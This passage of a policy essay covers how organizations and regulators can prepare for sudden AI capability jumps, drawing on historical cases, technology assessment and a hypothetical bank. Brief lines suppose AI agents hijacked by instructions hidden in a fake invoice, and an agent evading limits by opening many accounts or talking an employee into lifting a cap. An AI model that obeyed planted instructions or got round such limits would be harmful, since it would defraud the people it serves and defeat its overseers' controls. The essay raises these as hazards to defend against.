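Researchers got Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to perform on a par with o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI, by having it produce many answers and repeatedly combine them. Neither model is especially powerful by 2026 standards, but if the method also works on stronger models, a model below a regulatory threshold could perform like one above it. The tools built around a model can matter as much. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate system for misusing Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A developer can keep its model's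 weights secret, but once people know how to build such a system, the method spreads freely.

Goemans and colleagues propose that regulators also oversee the finished system, the company behind it, the authority people give to AI agents, and the cloud services that rent out computing power. They admit that some of these ideas may face insurmountable practical or legal obstacles. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in where regulators place duties, but the proposal would keep the rules for models.

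This criticism applies less to the AI Act than it would to a law that covered only models. The Act's original rules on uses apply to a bank's credit-scoring system regardless of which model it uses, and the code of practice for model developers calls for monitoring after release. The 2026 amendment also put the Commission's AI Office in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own model. If a different company builds the system, a national authority usually supervises it, and that authority may know much less about the model than the AI Office does.

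A criminal who assembles an attack tool from an open model is a harder problem, because he won't register as a provider. The remaining protection has to come from his targets' defenses and from any cloud service he rents.

### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans because the chemicals seemed harmless. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson lists this as a newly discovered way of doing harm, a type of risk that societies have generally handled slowly and with much conflict. Governments took 13 years to agree on a global treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

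The treaty began as a compromise in which industrial countries would halve their use of five CFCs by about 1999 and freeze their use of three related chemicals called halons. But negotiators also agreed on a way to change these limits. Expert panels review the evidence at least every four years. Member countries can then tighten the limits on chemicals already listed, by a two-thirds vote if they can't reach consensus. The new limits bind every member about six months after formal notice, and national parliaments don't have to ratify them.

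Countries soon used this power. In 1990 they replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrial countries four years earlier, to 1996. Developing countries got until 2010 and received money to help them switch. A 2022 scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

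The Montreal Protocol's negotiators knew too little in 1987 to choose the right target for CFCs, but they could correct it later. They also had advantages that AI regulators lack. A few chemical companies made CFCs, and substitutes became available fairly quickly. The damage built up over decades, so five years with a weak target was tolerable.

The treaty's list of chemicals caused one problem because it left out hydrofluorocarbons, which many manufacturers used to replace CFCs. Hydrofluorocarbons don't deplete the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. Adding a chemical to the list requires a full amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Countries didn't agree to cut back hydrofluorocarbons until 2016, almost three decades after the original treaty.

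### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some of them feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumor virus might escape and infect people. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop the riskiest experiments, and in February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume them.

In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that sorted experiments by how dangerous they might be, prohibiting some and assigning the rest to four levels of laboratory security. For many experiments, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The NIH could revise the guidelines with the help of an advisory committee.

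Researchers then tested the fears. In one set of experiments, they put the DNA of a mouse tumor virus into laboratory bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. The NIH began relaxing the rules at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only basic precautions. Congress considered several bills on the subject in 1977 but passed none. If it had written the 1976 precautions into law, relaxing them would probably have taken much longer.

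It was safer to err on the side of strict rules at the start, because an unnecessary precaution wasted researchers' time and money, while an escaped organism might have been impossible to recall. The approach suited laboratories that depended on federal grants, but it would be much harder to apply to a technology that millions of people already used.

Parson doubts that anyone can be sure this success came from good judgment. The experts knew so little at first that the decision to resume may have been a gamble that happened to succeed. Because of the later experiments, luck is a less convincing explanation for relaxing the rules than for the decision to resume.

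### What separates the successes from the failures

The table compares the historical cases on four points.

| Case | Speed of harm | Can people reverse it? | Who could change the rule? | What did the rule name? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug lists | Weeks or months after a drug appeared | Deaths, no | Government, one drug or family at a time | Substances |
| Hip implants | Months to years | Only by more surgery | FDA, within limits set by Congress | Resemblance to earlier devices |
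| Derivatives | Hidden for years, then days | Only at great public cost | Congress, which had blocked the CFTC | A type of contract to exempt |
| CFCs | Decades | Yes, over decades | Member countries, by vote | Substances |
| Recombinant DNA | None observed | Probably not, if the fears had been right | NIH, without a new law | Experiments, by possible danger |

The clearest difference between the successes and the failures is the power to amend rules quickly. In both successes, a standing body could change the rule when evidence arrived, without a new law or treaty. The Commerce Department also relied on existing power when it quickly used export controls in 2026. But power alone isn't enough. The FDA could have closed the route for metal-on-metal hips much sooner than it did. The Montreal Protocol gave its members a regular occasion to act as well as the authority to do so.

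The faster harm develops, the more of it occurs before a slow correction takes effect. That speed can be hard to judge from outside. Regulators had ten years between the warning about derivatives and the crisis, but only days to respond once the crisis began. An organization that sees few incidents while its dependence on AI grows could similarly misjudge how much time it would have to respond.

Reversibility mattered less in these cases than Collingridge's condition might suggest. CFCs stay in the air for decades and nobody could remove them, but each year of delay added only part of the damage. The NIH couldn't rely on reversing an escape of recombinant DNA, so it set precautions in advance. Irreversible harm is most dangerous when it also happens faster than regulators can change the rules.

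Rules that name functions instead of items help less reliably. The Montreal Protocol began with a list of only eight chemicals and worked well, while Britain's 2016 ban on almost everything psychoactive had mixed results. A list works if its keepers can add items faster than other people can invent them. Drug chemists deliberately looked for whatever the law had missed, and people who misuse AI do the same. A rule about functions is therefore more attractive for AI misuse, but it has to be precise enough for courts and companies to apply. Two prosecutions under the British act collapsed over whether nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, was an exempt medicine, and in 2023 the government added it to the old list of named drugs.

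Five cases can't establish any of this firmly. They are famous because they ended in disaster or success, and each illustrates its mechanism unusually well. With so few, it would be easy to find another factor that fits, such as the number of companies involved. People also tend to forget warnings that came to nothing. Several regulators may have raised alarms like Born's about markets that never caused trouble, and a fair test of early action would have to include the drawbacks of their precautions.

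It is too soon to put the AI Act in either group. The last of its high-risk rules take effect in August 2028, more than seven years after the Commission proposed the law, and the AI systems they will then govern don't exist yet.

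## Can constructive technology assessment steer a technology during its design?

Most of the regulators in those cases dealt with products that others had already designed. Constructive technology assessment (CTA) involves users, critics and regulators while developers are still designing a technology. At that stage, fixing a problem can mean changing a drawing, which is much cheaper than recalling a hip implant.

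### Dutch origins

In 1972 the US Congress set up an Office of Technology Assessment, whose experts studied the likely effects of new technologies and advised lawmakers. Several European countries later founded similar bodies. These bodies' reports could shape a law, but designers were free to ignore them. Schot's encyclopedia entry *Constructive Technology Assessment* describes two separate tracks, in which laboratories invent things without having to consider the side effects and regulators later limit their use.

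The Dutch government asked for a different approach in 1984, and two years later it founded the Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment (NOTA). Schot (2001), in *Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development*, recounts how constructive technology assessment (CTA) emerged with NOTA's support while the organisation was still working out whom it should serve. One NOTA study recommended that every technology subsidy program spend at least 1% of its money on studying impacts from the start. In 1992 an evaluation recommended that NOTA concentrate on Parliament and public debate, and under its new name, the Rathenau Institute, it did much less CTA. Three years later, Rip, Schot and Misa (1995) presented CTA as a new paradigm in *Constructive Technology Assessment*, the opening chapter of the method's best-known book, *Managing Technology in Society*.

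Schot and Rip (1997), in *The past and future of constructive technology assessment*, wanted technology assessment to "reduce the human costs of trial and error learning" (quoted in Kuhlmann's *Constructive Technology Assessment*). Lindblom and Collingridge also relied on trial and error, but supporters of constructive technology assessment hope people can make some of the errors in discussion first.

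This makes CTA useful to an organization that declines to forecast. Participants repeatedly revise a present design, but they also have to think ahead. Schot assumes that nobody can predict how a technology will develop, so he concludes that designers should regularly consider possible effects, including after launch, and leave themselves room to postpone or change their choices. CTA therefore requires scenarios, but not dates or probabilities.

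### Three strategies

Schot and Rip name three ways to influence a technology as it develops. One is technology forcing, in which an authority demands a result that existing products can't deliver and lets developers find the means. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required a 90% cut in carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by the 1975 model year, before carmakers knew how to achieve it. The government postponed the deadlines more than once, but most 1975 models had catalytic converters. By 1981, new cars had to meet both original limits.

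The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that new cars emit about 99% less of the common pollutants than 1970 models did, so Schot is too harsh in writing that catalytic converters "barely made a dent" in pollution problems. But carmakers solved only the problem Congress had set them, which did not include carbon dioxide. A bank regulator could use the same strategy by requiring telephone checks to withstand the best voice-cloning tools on the market. Like the EU's ban on AI systems that make fake nudes, this requirement would expand as the technology advanced.

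Strategic niche management protects an immature technology in a limited setting while its makers and users learn from each other. Danish wind power is a good example, although researchers applied the label only afterwards. From 1979, Denmark paid 30% of the cost of a wind turbine if a government test station had approved the design. Turbine owners published figures on output and breakdowns, so buyers could compare manufacturers, and manufacturers could correct faults in the next small batch. The government gradually cut the subsidy and ended it in 1989, when Danish firms were among the world's leading suppliers. West Germany, by contrast, built a single giant turbine called Growian, which ran for only about 420 hours between 1983 and 1987.

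A niche works only if the technology stays inside it. A bank can try a chatbot on 1% of its customers and redesign it after their complaints, but it can't confine a voice-cloning tool that fraudsters have already downloaded.

The remaining strategy is to create "loci for alignment", Schot and Rip's term for places where developers and affected groups adjust to each other. In the 1990s, a Dutch program on sustainable technology asked whether new protein foods could replace meat. Companies, universities, supermarkets, ministries, and consumer and environmental groups met three times. They found that developers had paid too little attention to taste and texture, and several of the companies and universities then started new research programs. Schot counts this as a success with limits. Participants aimed for consensus and never discussed what people value in food, and nobody arranged for the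 groups to stay involved in the later research.

### A scenario workshop, step by step

In 2008 Arie Rip and Haico te Kulve described how to prepare such meetings for nanotechnology, when most of its products didn't exist yet. *Constructing Productive Engagement* (te Kulve and Rip, 2011) develops the method using the example of food packaging.

The organizers first study the industry, to learn who depends on whom. In food packaging they found a waiting game. Companies wanted to know the rules before they invested, while regulators waited for products before they wrote any rules. The organizers then wrote three scenarios, each starting from this impasse:

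- **Little nano:** Researchers turn to projects that pay off sooner, companies don't mind, and the big promises fade.
- **Regulation helps:** Under public pressure, agencies regulate the risks. Large companies welcome the certainty and proceed cautiously, but small ones struggle with the cost.
- **Thresholds are passed:** A few enthusiasts persuade critical campaign groups to join a shared platform by offering them influence over the products. Drug companies join later.

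None of the three scenarios has a date or probability, and te Kulve and Rip expect that reality could mix them. The scenarios also avoid much of what Nordmann and Rip disliked in speculative ethics, because each begins with choices that real companies and agencies already face.

Next, the organizers use their study to decide whom to invite. Retailers, for example, had to attend a workshop on packaging because they largely decide which kinds reach the shops. At the workshop, participants correct the scenarios, look for their own role in them, and consider what they might do differently.

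*Intervening in emerging nanotechnologies* (Van Merkerk, 2007) describes one such afternoon in detail. The subject was lab-on-a-chip technology, which shrinks laboratory tests onto a small device. Van Merkerk had first interviewed people in the field and helped each of them write a personal scenario, 54 in all. In February 2006, thirteen people with different roles in the field met in Utrecht and voted on which of ten issues from those scenarios to discuss. The question of what the real market would be in 2010 got the most votes, with eight, and the privacy of genetic information got none.

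They proposed issues of their own and discussed why useful devices often fail to reach patients. Someone suggested forming small coalitions to pay for trials. They then listed more than fifty possible applications in ten minutes, scored their favorites from zero to ten for feasibility and desirability, and discussed the results.

### What the workshops changed

Van Merkerk ran four workshops of this kind, questioned participants at the end, and interviewed them again two months later.

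| Effect | When | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted follow-up activities | Same day | 98% |
| Expected an effect on their work | Same day | Over 70% |
| Had changed their scenario, at least in details | Two months later | 85% |
| Now considered more people or issues in their work | Two months later | 75% |
| Had changed their strategy in some way | Two months later | About 19% |
| Had started something new as a result | Two months later | Only a few |

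One scientist went home full of plans for new research but then carried on as before. Others said they could change direction only when their current projects ended. The technology's developers had not begun any joint action with people outside their group.

Participants reported these changes themselves, and some may have changed their minds for other reasons. Still, it is plausible that an afternoon's discussion changes people's thinking more than their budgets. Two months is about how long the invented bank took to find and fix its refund error. A fraud team that had changed only its thinking by then would still be unprepared for a new voice-cloning tool.

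Van Merkerk also compared workshops attended only by researchers and companies with workshops that included health care professionals and other outsiders. Participants in the first kind discussed technical feasibility at length and kept guessing what absent groups would want. In the mixed workshops, someone from those groups could tell them. One health care professional explained that a bedside test saves staff from waiting for a laboratory result, and two participants still remembered this two months later. This is a reason for a bank to invite a phone company and a few fraud victims instead of guessing what they would say.

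Te Kulve (2011) similarly found in *Anticipatory Interventions and the Co-Evolution of Nanotechnology and Society* that people in food packaging and drug delivery considered wider social questions than one would expect from their jobs.

### Insiders and power

CTA organizers need developers to attend, so critics suspect the organizers of working on the developers' terms. Some of the Dutch record supports this suspicion. Most of the other exercises in the sustainable technology program left out users and citizens, partly because managers needed to attract businesses, the only source of lasting funding. In 1996 the government invited the public to discuss whether Rotterdam needed a new harbor, but many senior officials and industry representatives stayed out and commented afterwards. The government decided to build the harbor, although it also agreed to measures and studies that Schot thinks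 would not have happened without the discussion. In a survey, 71% of participants said citizens had little influence on the outcome.

Genus and Stirling make the related complaint that supporters of responsible innovation, which borrows from CTA, talk about mutual learning but make little explicit provision for differences in power. They add that public events held by invitation can reinforce decisions others have already made. The research institute ZSI, in *Constructive Technology Assessment*, lists increasing the acceptance of technologies among the things CTA helps people reflect on. A critic at a CTA workshop could therefore reasonably wonder whether the organizers want her advice or just want her to accept the technology.

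te Kulve and Rip reply that some people dominate any discussion, and that organizers are themselves limited by their sponsors. They would write the inequalities into the scenarios so that participants can see and discuss who depends on whom. Other defenders add that CTA aims at better technology, and that it is wrong to judge it as an exercise in democracy. On this view, organizers are right to seek out people with influence. When residents of Groningen held four workshops on the city's traffic in 1995, they produced feasible designs, but no traffic engineer was there to discuss them.

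The defenders are right that designers have to take part, but they have no good answer when designers refuse. Te Kulve and Rip mention that DuPont worked with an environmental group on the risks of nanomaterials, whereas Monsanto refused to discuss its genetically modified products with such groups. A government can do something about a company like Monsanto when a workshop organizer can't, which is a good reason to keep technology forcing among the strategies.

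People who didn't take part in the discussions may also reject what the participants agree on. In Colmar, France, researchers and local groups jointly designed a field trial of genetically modified vines, which opponents of such crops destroyed in 2010.

### Abilities that nobody designed

CTA works best when people can connect a design feature to its effects. If campaigners object to silver particles in a food wrapper, the manufacturer can leave the particles out. An AI developer chooses the training data and methods but discovers some of the model's abilities only after training, so workshop participants can't ask for changes to an ability that nobody knows the model will have.

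OpenAI encountered an example of this in 2024 while testing GPT-4o's voice mode. On rare occasions the model began imitating the user's voice, which OpenAI had not intended. The company trained the model to keep to a few preset voices recorded by actors, and added a separate program that checks the output and blocks it if the voice doesn't match. OpenAI could fix the fault without having foreseen it because it controlled everything between the model and the user.

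A CTA workshop on AI could therefore concentrate on what people can still change after training. The examples below are for the invented bank.

| What people can steer | Who decides | Example | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Developer | Banks can test a new voice model before the public gets it | Someone publishes a similar model's weights |
| Tools | Bank | The chatbot can read a balance but not send money | Departments add tools one by one and nobody checks the combination |
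| Interface | Developer or bank | The model can speak only in preset voices | A user runs the model without the interface |
| Uses | Bank or regulator | Staff never move money on the strength of a voice alone | Staff make exceptions for callers who sound upset |

The rule about moving money would help most in a jump, because the bank can apply it without the developer's cooperation.

Some AI projects already partly resemble CTA. In March 2024 OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, which could imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording. OpenAI gave access to a small group of partners, required the original speaker's consent, and sought comments from governments, media and civil society before deciding on a wider release. It also gave banks a useful warning to stop using voices to identify customers, though they still had to act on it.

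In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then used the results to train a model, which showed less social bias than a model trained on the company's own principles and did about as well on language and mathematics. The public influenced a model during training, which is close to what CTA's founders wanted. But participants voted online and did not work through design options with engineers, so the project had some of the weakness that Schot saw in Groningen. They also influenced how the model behaved rather than what it could do.

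Speed is also a problem. Van Merkerk's interviews and workshops took about nine months, and AI models improve so quickly that scenarios from the first interviews could be out of date by the last workshop. Most of that time went into preparation, however, and each participant spent no more than a day in total. A bank that already knows its suppliers, regulators and customers could hold a workshop within a few weeks and repeat it whenever a major model comes out. The workshop would be more useful if everyone who attended had the authority to make changes right away.

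## Can anticipatory governance prepare without predicting?

A workshop on each new model works best if attendees can already imagine several futures, listen to outsiders and change their own work. Anticipatory governance is an attempt to build those abilities before anyone needs them. *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston, 2010) defines it as a society-wide capacity to use many kinds of information to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". In the last phrase, Guston accepts Collingridge's point that the chance to act can run out.

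David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, distinguishes anticipation from prediction. He traces "anticipation" to the Latin for taking hold of something beforehand, and links it to "capacity". By his definition, a fraud team that has trained two people to switch off the bank's voice check has anticipated an attack, even if it doesn't know when one will come. Predicting the right month without training anyone would not count as anticipation.

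Nordmann (2014), a critic of Guston's approach, gives an example that supports this distinction in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*. Physics students had to run across a basketball court and drop a ball so that it would bounce on a marked spot. They knew the law of inertia, under which the ball keeps moving forward as it falls, but many let go directly above the spot and missed.

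### The center at Arizona State

In 2003 the US Congress passed a law that called for social concerns and regular public input to play a part in federally funded nanotechnology research. The National Science Foundation then paid Arizona State University $6.2 million to run a Center for Nanotechnology in Society from 2005 to 2010. This was less than half of the $13 million the university had proposed, so the center dropped two of its four research themes, including environment, health and safety.

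The center divided its work into foresight, engagement and integration. For foresight, staff used the scientific literature to write short scenes about possible products, then had researchers correct the technical errors. The center also held scenario workshops, including one for a laboratory developing a tabletop device to find signs of disease in a drop of blood or saliva before the patient felt ill. Guston reports that the researchers changed the focus of their work afterwards. Staff judged whether scenarios were plausible but did not give them probabilities. They soon found that nobody had a clear account of what makes a future plausible, and organized an international workshop on the question.

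For public engagement, the center brought together ordinary citizens in six places across the United States in spring 2008, with some sessions online, to discuss using nanotechnology to enhance human abilities. Guston thinks the discussions showed that lay people can make discerning judgments about an emerging technology. He accepts that concerns about the online sessions and about how much such an event demands of participants were reasonable.

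Integration put social scientists to work alongside laboratory researchers. Guston argues that the three activities must happen together because each depends on the others. For example, a bank's fraud team might write a scenario about cloned voices and show it to customers. The customers might say they would rather wait a day for a large transfer than risk their savings. The engineers building the bank's new phone system would then need to hear this while they can still add a delay.

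Guston later answered several criticisms in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014). Skeptics had said that nanotechnology was too indistinct to govern, that the public knew almost nothing about it, and that social scientists became complicit in scientists' hubris by working so closely with them. He concluded that his approach might not fully solve the problem of governing technology but could help push it in a humane direction.

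### Social scientists in the laboratory

Integration has the best data of the three activities. Erik Fisher, also at Arizona State, calls his method "midstream modulation". Politicians decide upstream which research to fund, and regulators decide downstream how people may use the results. In between, researchers make many small choices about materials, methods and goals. Social and ethical matters already affect these choices without anyone noticing. *Sociotechnical integration research* describes how researchers first notice these influences and then deliberately take them into account.

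Fisher developed the method over 33 months in an engineering laboratory. He then set up the Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR) project to test whether it would work elsewhere in less time. Social scientists and humanities scholars, many of them doctoral students, carried out 30 studies in laboratories in 13 countries, ideally for 12 weeks each. They used a set of questions about whatever a researcher was deciding, such as what the goal was, what the alternatives were and whom the work might affect. The researchers were free to ignore anything that came up.

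Fisher told the National Science Foundation that researchers came to see their work differently in 93% of the studies. Some 83% recorded more discussion of values, and 66% recorded practical changes to procedures or research directions. The visitors' use of the questions seems to have made a large difference. All 11 studies that frequently used the questions recorded changes in practice, as did nine of the 11 that used them less often, judging from Fisher's percentages. None of the eight studies that did not build the visits around the questions recorded such changes.

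This pattern is striking, but the visitors chose whether to use the questions. Some laboratories were suspicious at first, and researchers called their visitors "spies". A visitor with reluctant hosts may not have used the questions, and those hosts would probably have changed little anyway. The visitors also recorded the results, and the project had no comparison group of laboratories without a visitor.

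Most of the changes were small. Fisher and Guston (2012), in *STIR*, describe a laboratory where several people started wearing lab coats again after a visitor asked about safety. In another, a researcher dismissed a conversation about disposal as a waste of time, but soon stopped throwing nanomaterials into the city's rubbish and called a meeting about how to dispose of them. Those who attended could not settle the question. A year and a half after one study, the laboratory's director said that only some changes had lasted. He thought a change lasted only if it fitted a student's own reasons for doing the research.

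The method could still help with a capability jump, depending on which decisions people discuss. A conversation about lab coats would not help, but one about the chatbot's permissions might. Suppose an engineer at the bank lets the chatbot move money because that is the default setting. A colleague who regularly asks what else he could do might persuade him to restrict it to reading balances. That would limit the damage from a much more capable model later, even if neither of them was thinking about one.

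Brian Wynne, commenting on one of the STIR studies, says that research on genetically modified crops changed direction mainly because of fierce public controversy from about 1996 to 2004, when protesters destroyed publicly funded field trials. Social scientists took part too, but he gives them a smaller role.

### Nordmann's objections and Urueña's reply

Nordmann agrees that it is always good to be prepared, but denies that this requires knowledge of the future. He distinguishes two senses of "the future". In the trivial sense, it is the next moment in the world people already know. A pilot can train for engine failure in a thunderstorm because versions of it have happened before. In the other sense, the future is a different world, in which new technology has also changed people's habits and values. Nobody today can know how the people in that world would judge their own technology, so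 Nordmann thinks it is confused, and rather paternalistic, to plan for them.

Nordmann also thinks that people who try too hard to imagine the future may miss what is in front of them. His example is fracking, an old idea that surprised policymakers because they expected the latest science to decide where energy would come from. The attacks that British officials observed in the autumn of 2026 fit this warning, since they exploited old weaknesses. Nordmann also objects that anticipation gives people the illusion that they can control history. He recommends vigilance, much of which is the same as present-focused mitigation. It involves learning from past surprises, bracing for the worst and tracking the consequences of decisions as they appear.

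Nordmann's two futures are hard to tell apart in practice. He counts human cloning among the surprises of the known world, although people had cloned only animals. Yet he puts mind-reading machines outside it. A better voice-cloning tool clearly belongs to the known world, so he should not object if the bank prepares for one. It is much less clear where he would put an AI system that can run a company.

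Urueña (2022) replies in *Responsibility through Anticipation?* that Nordmann has attacked only one kind of anticipation. Urueña distinguishes four kinds, and the table adds examples from the invented bank.

| Kind of anticipation | What people do | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Predictivist | Estimate what will happen | Put a 30% chance on a successful voice attack within a year |
| Strategic | Choose a future to reach or avoid, and steer by it | Aim for a phone line that never relies on a voice alone |
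| Exploratory | Compare several plausible futures | Work through three different attacks without ranking them |
| Critical-hermeneutic | Examine other people's pictures of the future | Ask why a vendor says every phone check will soon fail |

Urueña says that supporters of anticipatory governance reject predictivist anticipation, and that Nordmann favors the critical-hermeneutic kind without calling it anticipation. Urueña also tests a complaint from Nordmann's 2007 paper, that people begin to treat an imagined future as a fact. That paper was about speculative ethics, but the danger exists here too, since a bank that plans for one kind of attack may stop noticing others.

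The dispute is partly about what "anticipation" means. Nordmann practices it in the broad sense that covers everything in the table, while Guston doesn't recommend it in the narrow sense of knowing what will come. But Urueña concedes that strategic and exploratory exercises can also distract people or give them a false sense of control. Whether they do depends on how people run them, and he doesn't think theory alone can settle the question.

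### Many futures, one plan

*The Anticipatory Governance of Sustainable Futures* (Muiderman, 2022) uses policy documents, interviews and focus groups to study how climate planning works in practice in West Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia and Central America. It examines twelve planning processes in detail and also studies an international network of people who plan for the future of food.

Most of the planners combined several ideas of the future; they might use a computer model to estimate what was probable and then ask local people what they hoped for. Yet the policies that followed were mostly technical plans for reducing predicted risks. Organizers tended to fit participants' visions into existing policies without questioning those policies. *Is anticipatory governance opening up or closing down future possibilities?* (2023), a later article from the same research, adds that relying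 on futures experts based mostly in the Global North may further narrow the range of futures considered.

Muiderman draws on work by Andy Stirling to explain how this can happen without anyone intending it. Officials want a clear recommendation, so organizers turn disagreement into consensus and present the results in a form that suits existing plans. A budget form could have the same effect at a bank. Suppose staff spend a day on three scenarios, and the finance department then asks for the expected yearly loss from each. The fraud team can use past records to estimate $90,000 for refund errors. It has no figure for an attack by thousands of AI agents, so it leaves that space blank, and the finance department treats the blank as zero.

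Muiderman's evidence concerns climate and food, and people planning for AI may behave differently. She also studied what policies said, not how well anyone coped with a later drought or flood, so a narrow plan may sometimes have been a good one. Still, her finding seriously weakens the hope that open discussion will prepare an organization for a surprise, because unfamiliar possibilities are the most likely to be dropped before anyone spends money.

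### The technological horizon

In his Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Seth Lazar proposes a way to choose which futures to take seriously. His "technological horizon" includes only futures in which the AI system is a plausible extension of one that exists and the surrounding laws, businesses and habits stay roughly as they are. If either the system or its surroundings could vary without limit, there would be too many possibilities to think about. Within the horizon, people look for particular hazards and benefits instead of predicting the overall outcome.

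Lazar's main example is AI agents, which use a language model to carry out long tasks without direct supervision. In April 2025, he thought that unreliability might stall them, that they might learn to do almost anything a competent person can do on a computer, or that they might far surpass people. He expected them to concentrate power further in an economy dominated by large technology platforms, since agents extend the reach of whoever directs them. He presents this as one hazard among others and does not conclude that the platforms are bound to win.

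The hypothetical bank can use the same method. Suppose its customers start letting AI agents manage their savings. The bank currently treats anyone with the right password as the customer and lets customers move their savings at any hour.

The bank has 100,000 customers with an average of $20,000 each, and 10,000 of them tell their agents to find the best interest rate. Then a rival bank raises its rate. If those customers had to move the money themselves, they might take a year, and the bank would lose about $4 million in deposits a week. Their agents could move all $200 million, a tenth of the bank's deposits, in an afternoon. Agents also read text that strangers have written, so a fake invoice could contain instructions to pay a thief. And if thousands of customers use the same model, a trick that works on one agent may work on all of them.

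The bank can address each hazard now by capping the total that agents may move in a day, delaying their payments to new recipients, and giving them a separate login that it can suspend without locking out customers. It can do this without deciding whether agents will become popular or be good for banking overall. If agents stall, the bank has spent some money on a login system it hardly needs. If they become as capable as people, the limits could save it from large, sudden losses. If they far surpass people, the limits may fail, because an agent might open many small accounts or talk an employee into lifting the cap.

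### Beyond the horizon

Lazar uses "transformative AI" for systems that would quickly change almost every part of society and whose abilities nobody can foresee in detail. He thinks reasoning about anything beyond the horizon is usually a bad strategy, because it rarely leads to a specific action and better evidence will eventually replace it. But he suspects transformative AI is within the horizon. He expects today's leading companies to build it, on an architecture much like the present one, in a world whose main institutions are still recognizable. To illustrate the continuity in architecture, he says that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 is similar in design to OpenAI's GPT-2.

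That example counts against him. GPT-2 often became incoherent after a few paragraphs, while R1 can work through difficult mathematics. A researcher who understood GPT-2's architecture perfectly in 2019 would still not have known what R1 could do. Lazar himself says that before reasoning models appeared, one could plausibly argue that language models had a built-in limit, partly because they could not reconsider a step. A careful person who planned only for capabilities within that limit would have left out the most important gain of 2024.

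Institutions can also change suddenly, and a capability jump may be the cause, as when the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models after the Mythos announcement. A large enough jump could invalidate both assumptions that define the horizon when people most need to reason well about what comes next.

For such cases, Lazar suggests preparing the philosophical equivalent of standard operating procedures, which people could adapt at short notice. He also suggests listing which assumptions behind present institutions a new kind of AI would undermine. For example, moral and political theories assume that people have roughly equal abilities and depend on each other, and software that can copy itself fits neither assumption.

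A bank could make its own list of the assumptions behind its fraud controls. These may include that a voice belongs to one person, that a thief can make only one call at a time, and that a long, patient conversation is too expensive for a criminal to fake. The list requires no dates or probabilities, and staff can check it when something strange happens. But it doesn't stop any attack by itself, and people can list only the assumptions they notice, as Japanese companies' reliance on their language shows.

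### A panel on European AI rules

Ojanen and colleagues applied anticipatory governance directly to AI, using a policy Delphi. In an ordinary Delphi study, experts answer questionnaires anonymously over several rounds and revise their answers until they approach a consensus. A policy Delphi is meant to bring out experts' disagreements and the available policy options. The researchers invited 203 experts in spring 2024. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, but only 12 took part in both.

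In the first round, 81% of respondents thought AI was likely to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. Some 86% wanted strong global governance of AI by the end of the decade, but only 28% expected it. The researchers call this a gap between desirability and probability, and they found a similar gap for citizen participation.

In the second questionnaire, respondents rated measures for keeping the EU's AI Act useful as the technology changed. The table gives the share who rated each one somewhat or very important.

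| Measure | Share of experts |
|---|---|
| Enough resources for enforcement | 84% |
| Updates through secondary legislation | 78% |
| A definition of AI that doesn't depend on a particular technology | 61% |
| Official test environments for new AI systems | 50% |

This ranking is sensible advice for anyone who can't predict the next jump, since a well-staffed regulator can respond to many kinds of surprise. The historical cases also support the point about amendment. But the ranking is only the panel's opinion about what would work. The researchers also didn't show the panel the first round's detailed results, so experts had little chance to change their minds in response to one another.

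The study shows how hard it is to leave prediction out. Although its purpose was to explore options, its first questionnaire included questions about how likely various events were, some of them by a given date. The study also offers a small example of the narrowing Muiderman describes. Several experts stressed citizen participation in their written comments, but it came last when they had to rank priorities for AI governance.

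### Discussion and response time

An organization is better prepared for a jump if it can put a working countermeasure in place sooner, or can withstand more harm in the meantime. None of these studies measured either. The STIR visitors recorded conversations and changes in the laboratory, Muiderman examined plans, and the Delphi panel gave opinions. There is good evidence that such methods lead people to consider more possibilities, and some evidence that regular questions about real decisions change what people do. It is reasonable to guess that these effects would help an organization cope with a sudden gain in capability, but these studies don't show that they would.

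Nanotechnology could not show whether people trained in anticipatory governance would respond faster than others to a sudden jump in capability. Guston's center wrote its scenes of the future partly because the nanotechnology products on sale in 2010 gave so little hint of a revolution, and the people it trained never had to deal with a product that became many times more powerful within a year.

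Testing this directly would not be difficult. Half of a group of banks, chosen at random, could hold scenario workshops and place someone like a STIR visitor in their fraud teams for 12 weeks. Six months later, testers would call every bank with a cloned voice, at a time known only to a few senior managers, and record how long each bank took to notice and to switch to another check. If the banks that held workshops still needed nine weeks, the program would have improved their discussions without speeding up their response.

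## What can an organization prepare if it will not forecast?

Workshops and tests cost money, so a bank that declines to forecast still has to decide whether to pay for them. Either choice is a bet on how likely a capability jump is, but the bet requires much less knowledge of the future than it seems to.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a new AI tool could defeat the security checks on the website where the invented bank's business customers make payments. Fraud would cost the bank $1 million a month until it replaced the checks. Replacing them would take nine months without preparation, or three months if the bank had already spent $200,000 on choosing a replacement, testing it and training staff to install it. All these numbers are illustrative.

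Call the cost of preparing K, the loss per month of exposure L, and the response times without and with preparation T<sub>u</sub> and T<sub>p</sub>. Let p be the probability that the tool appears while the preparation is still useful. Without preparation, the bank's average loss is p × L × T<sub>u</sub>. With preparation, the bank pays K whatever happens, and its average loss from fraud falls to p × L × T<sub>p</sub>. The two totals are equal at the break-even probability, p*:

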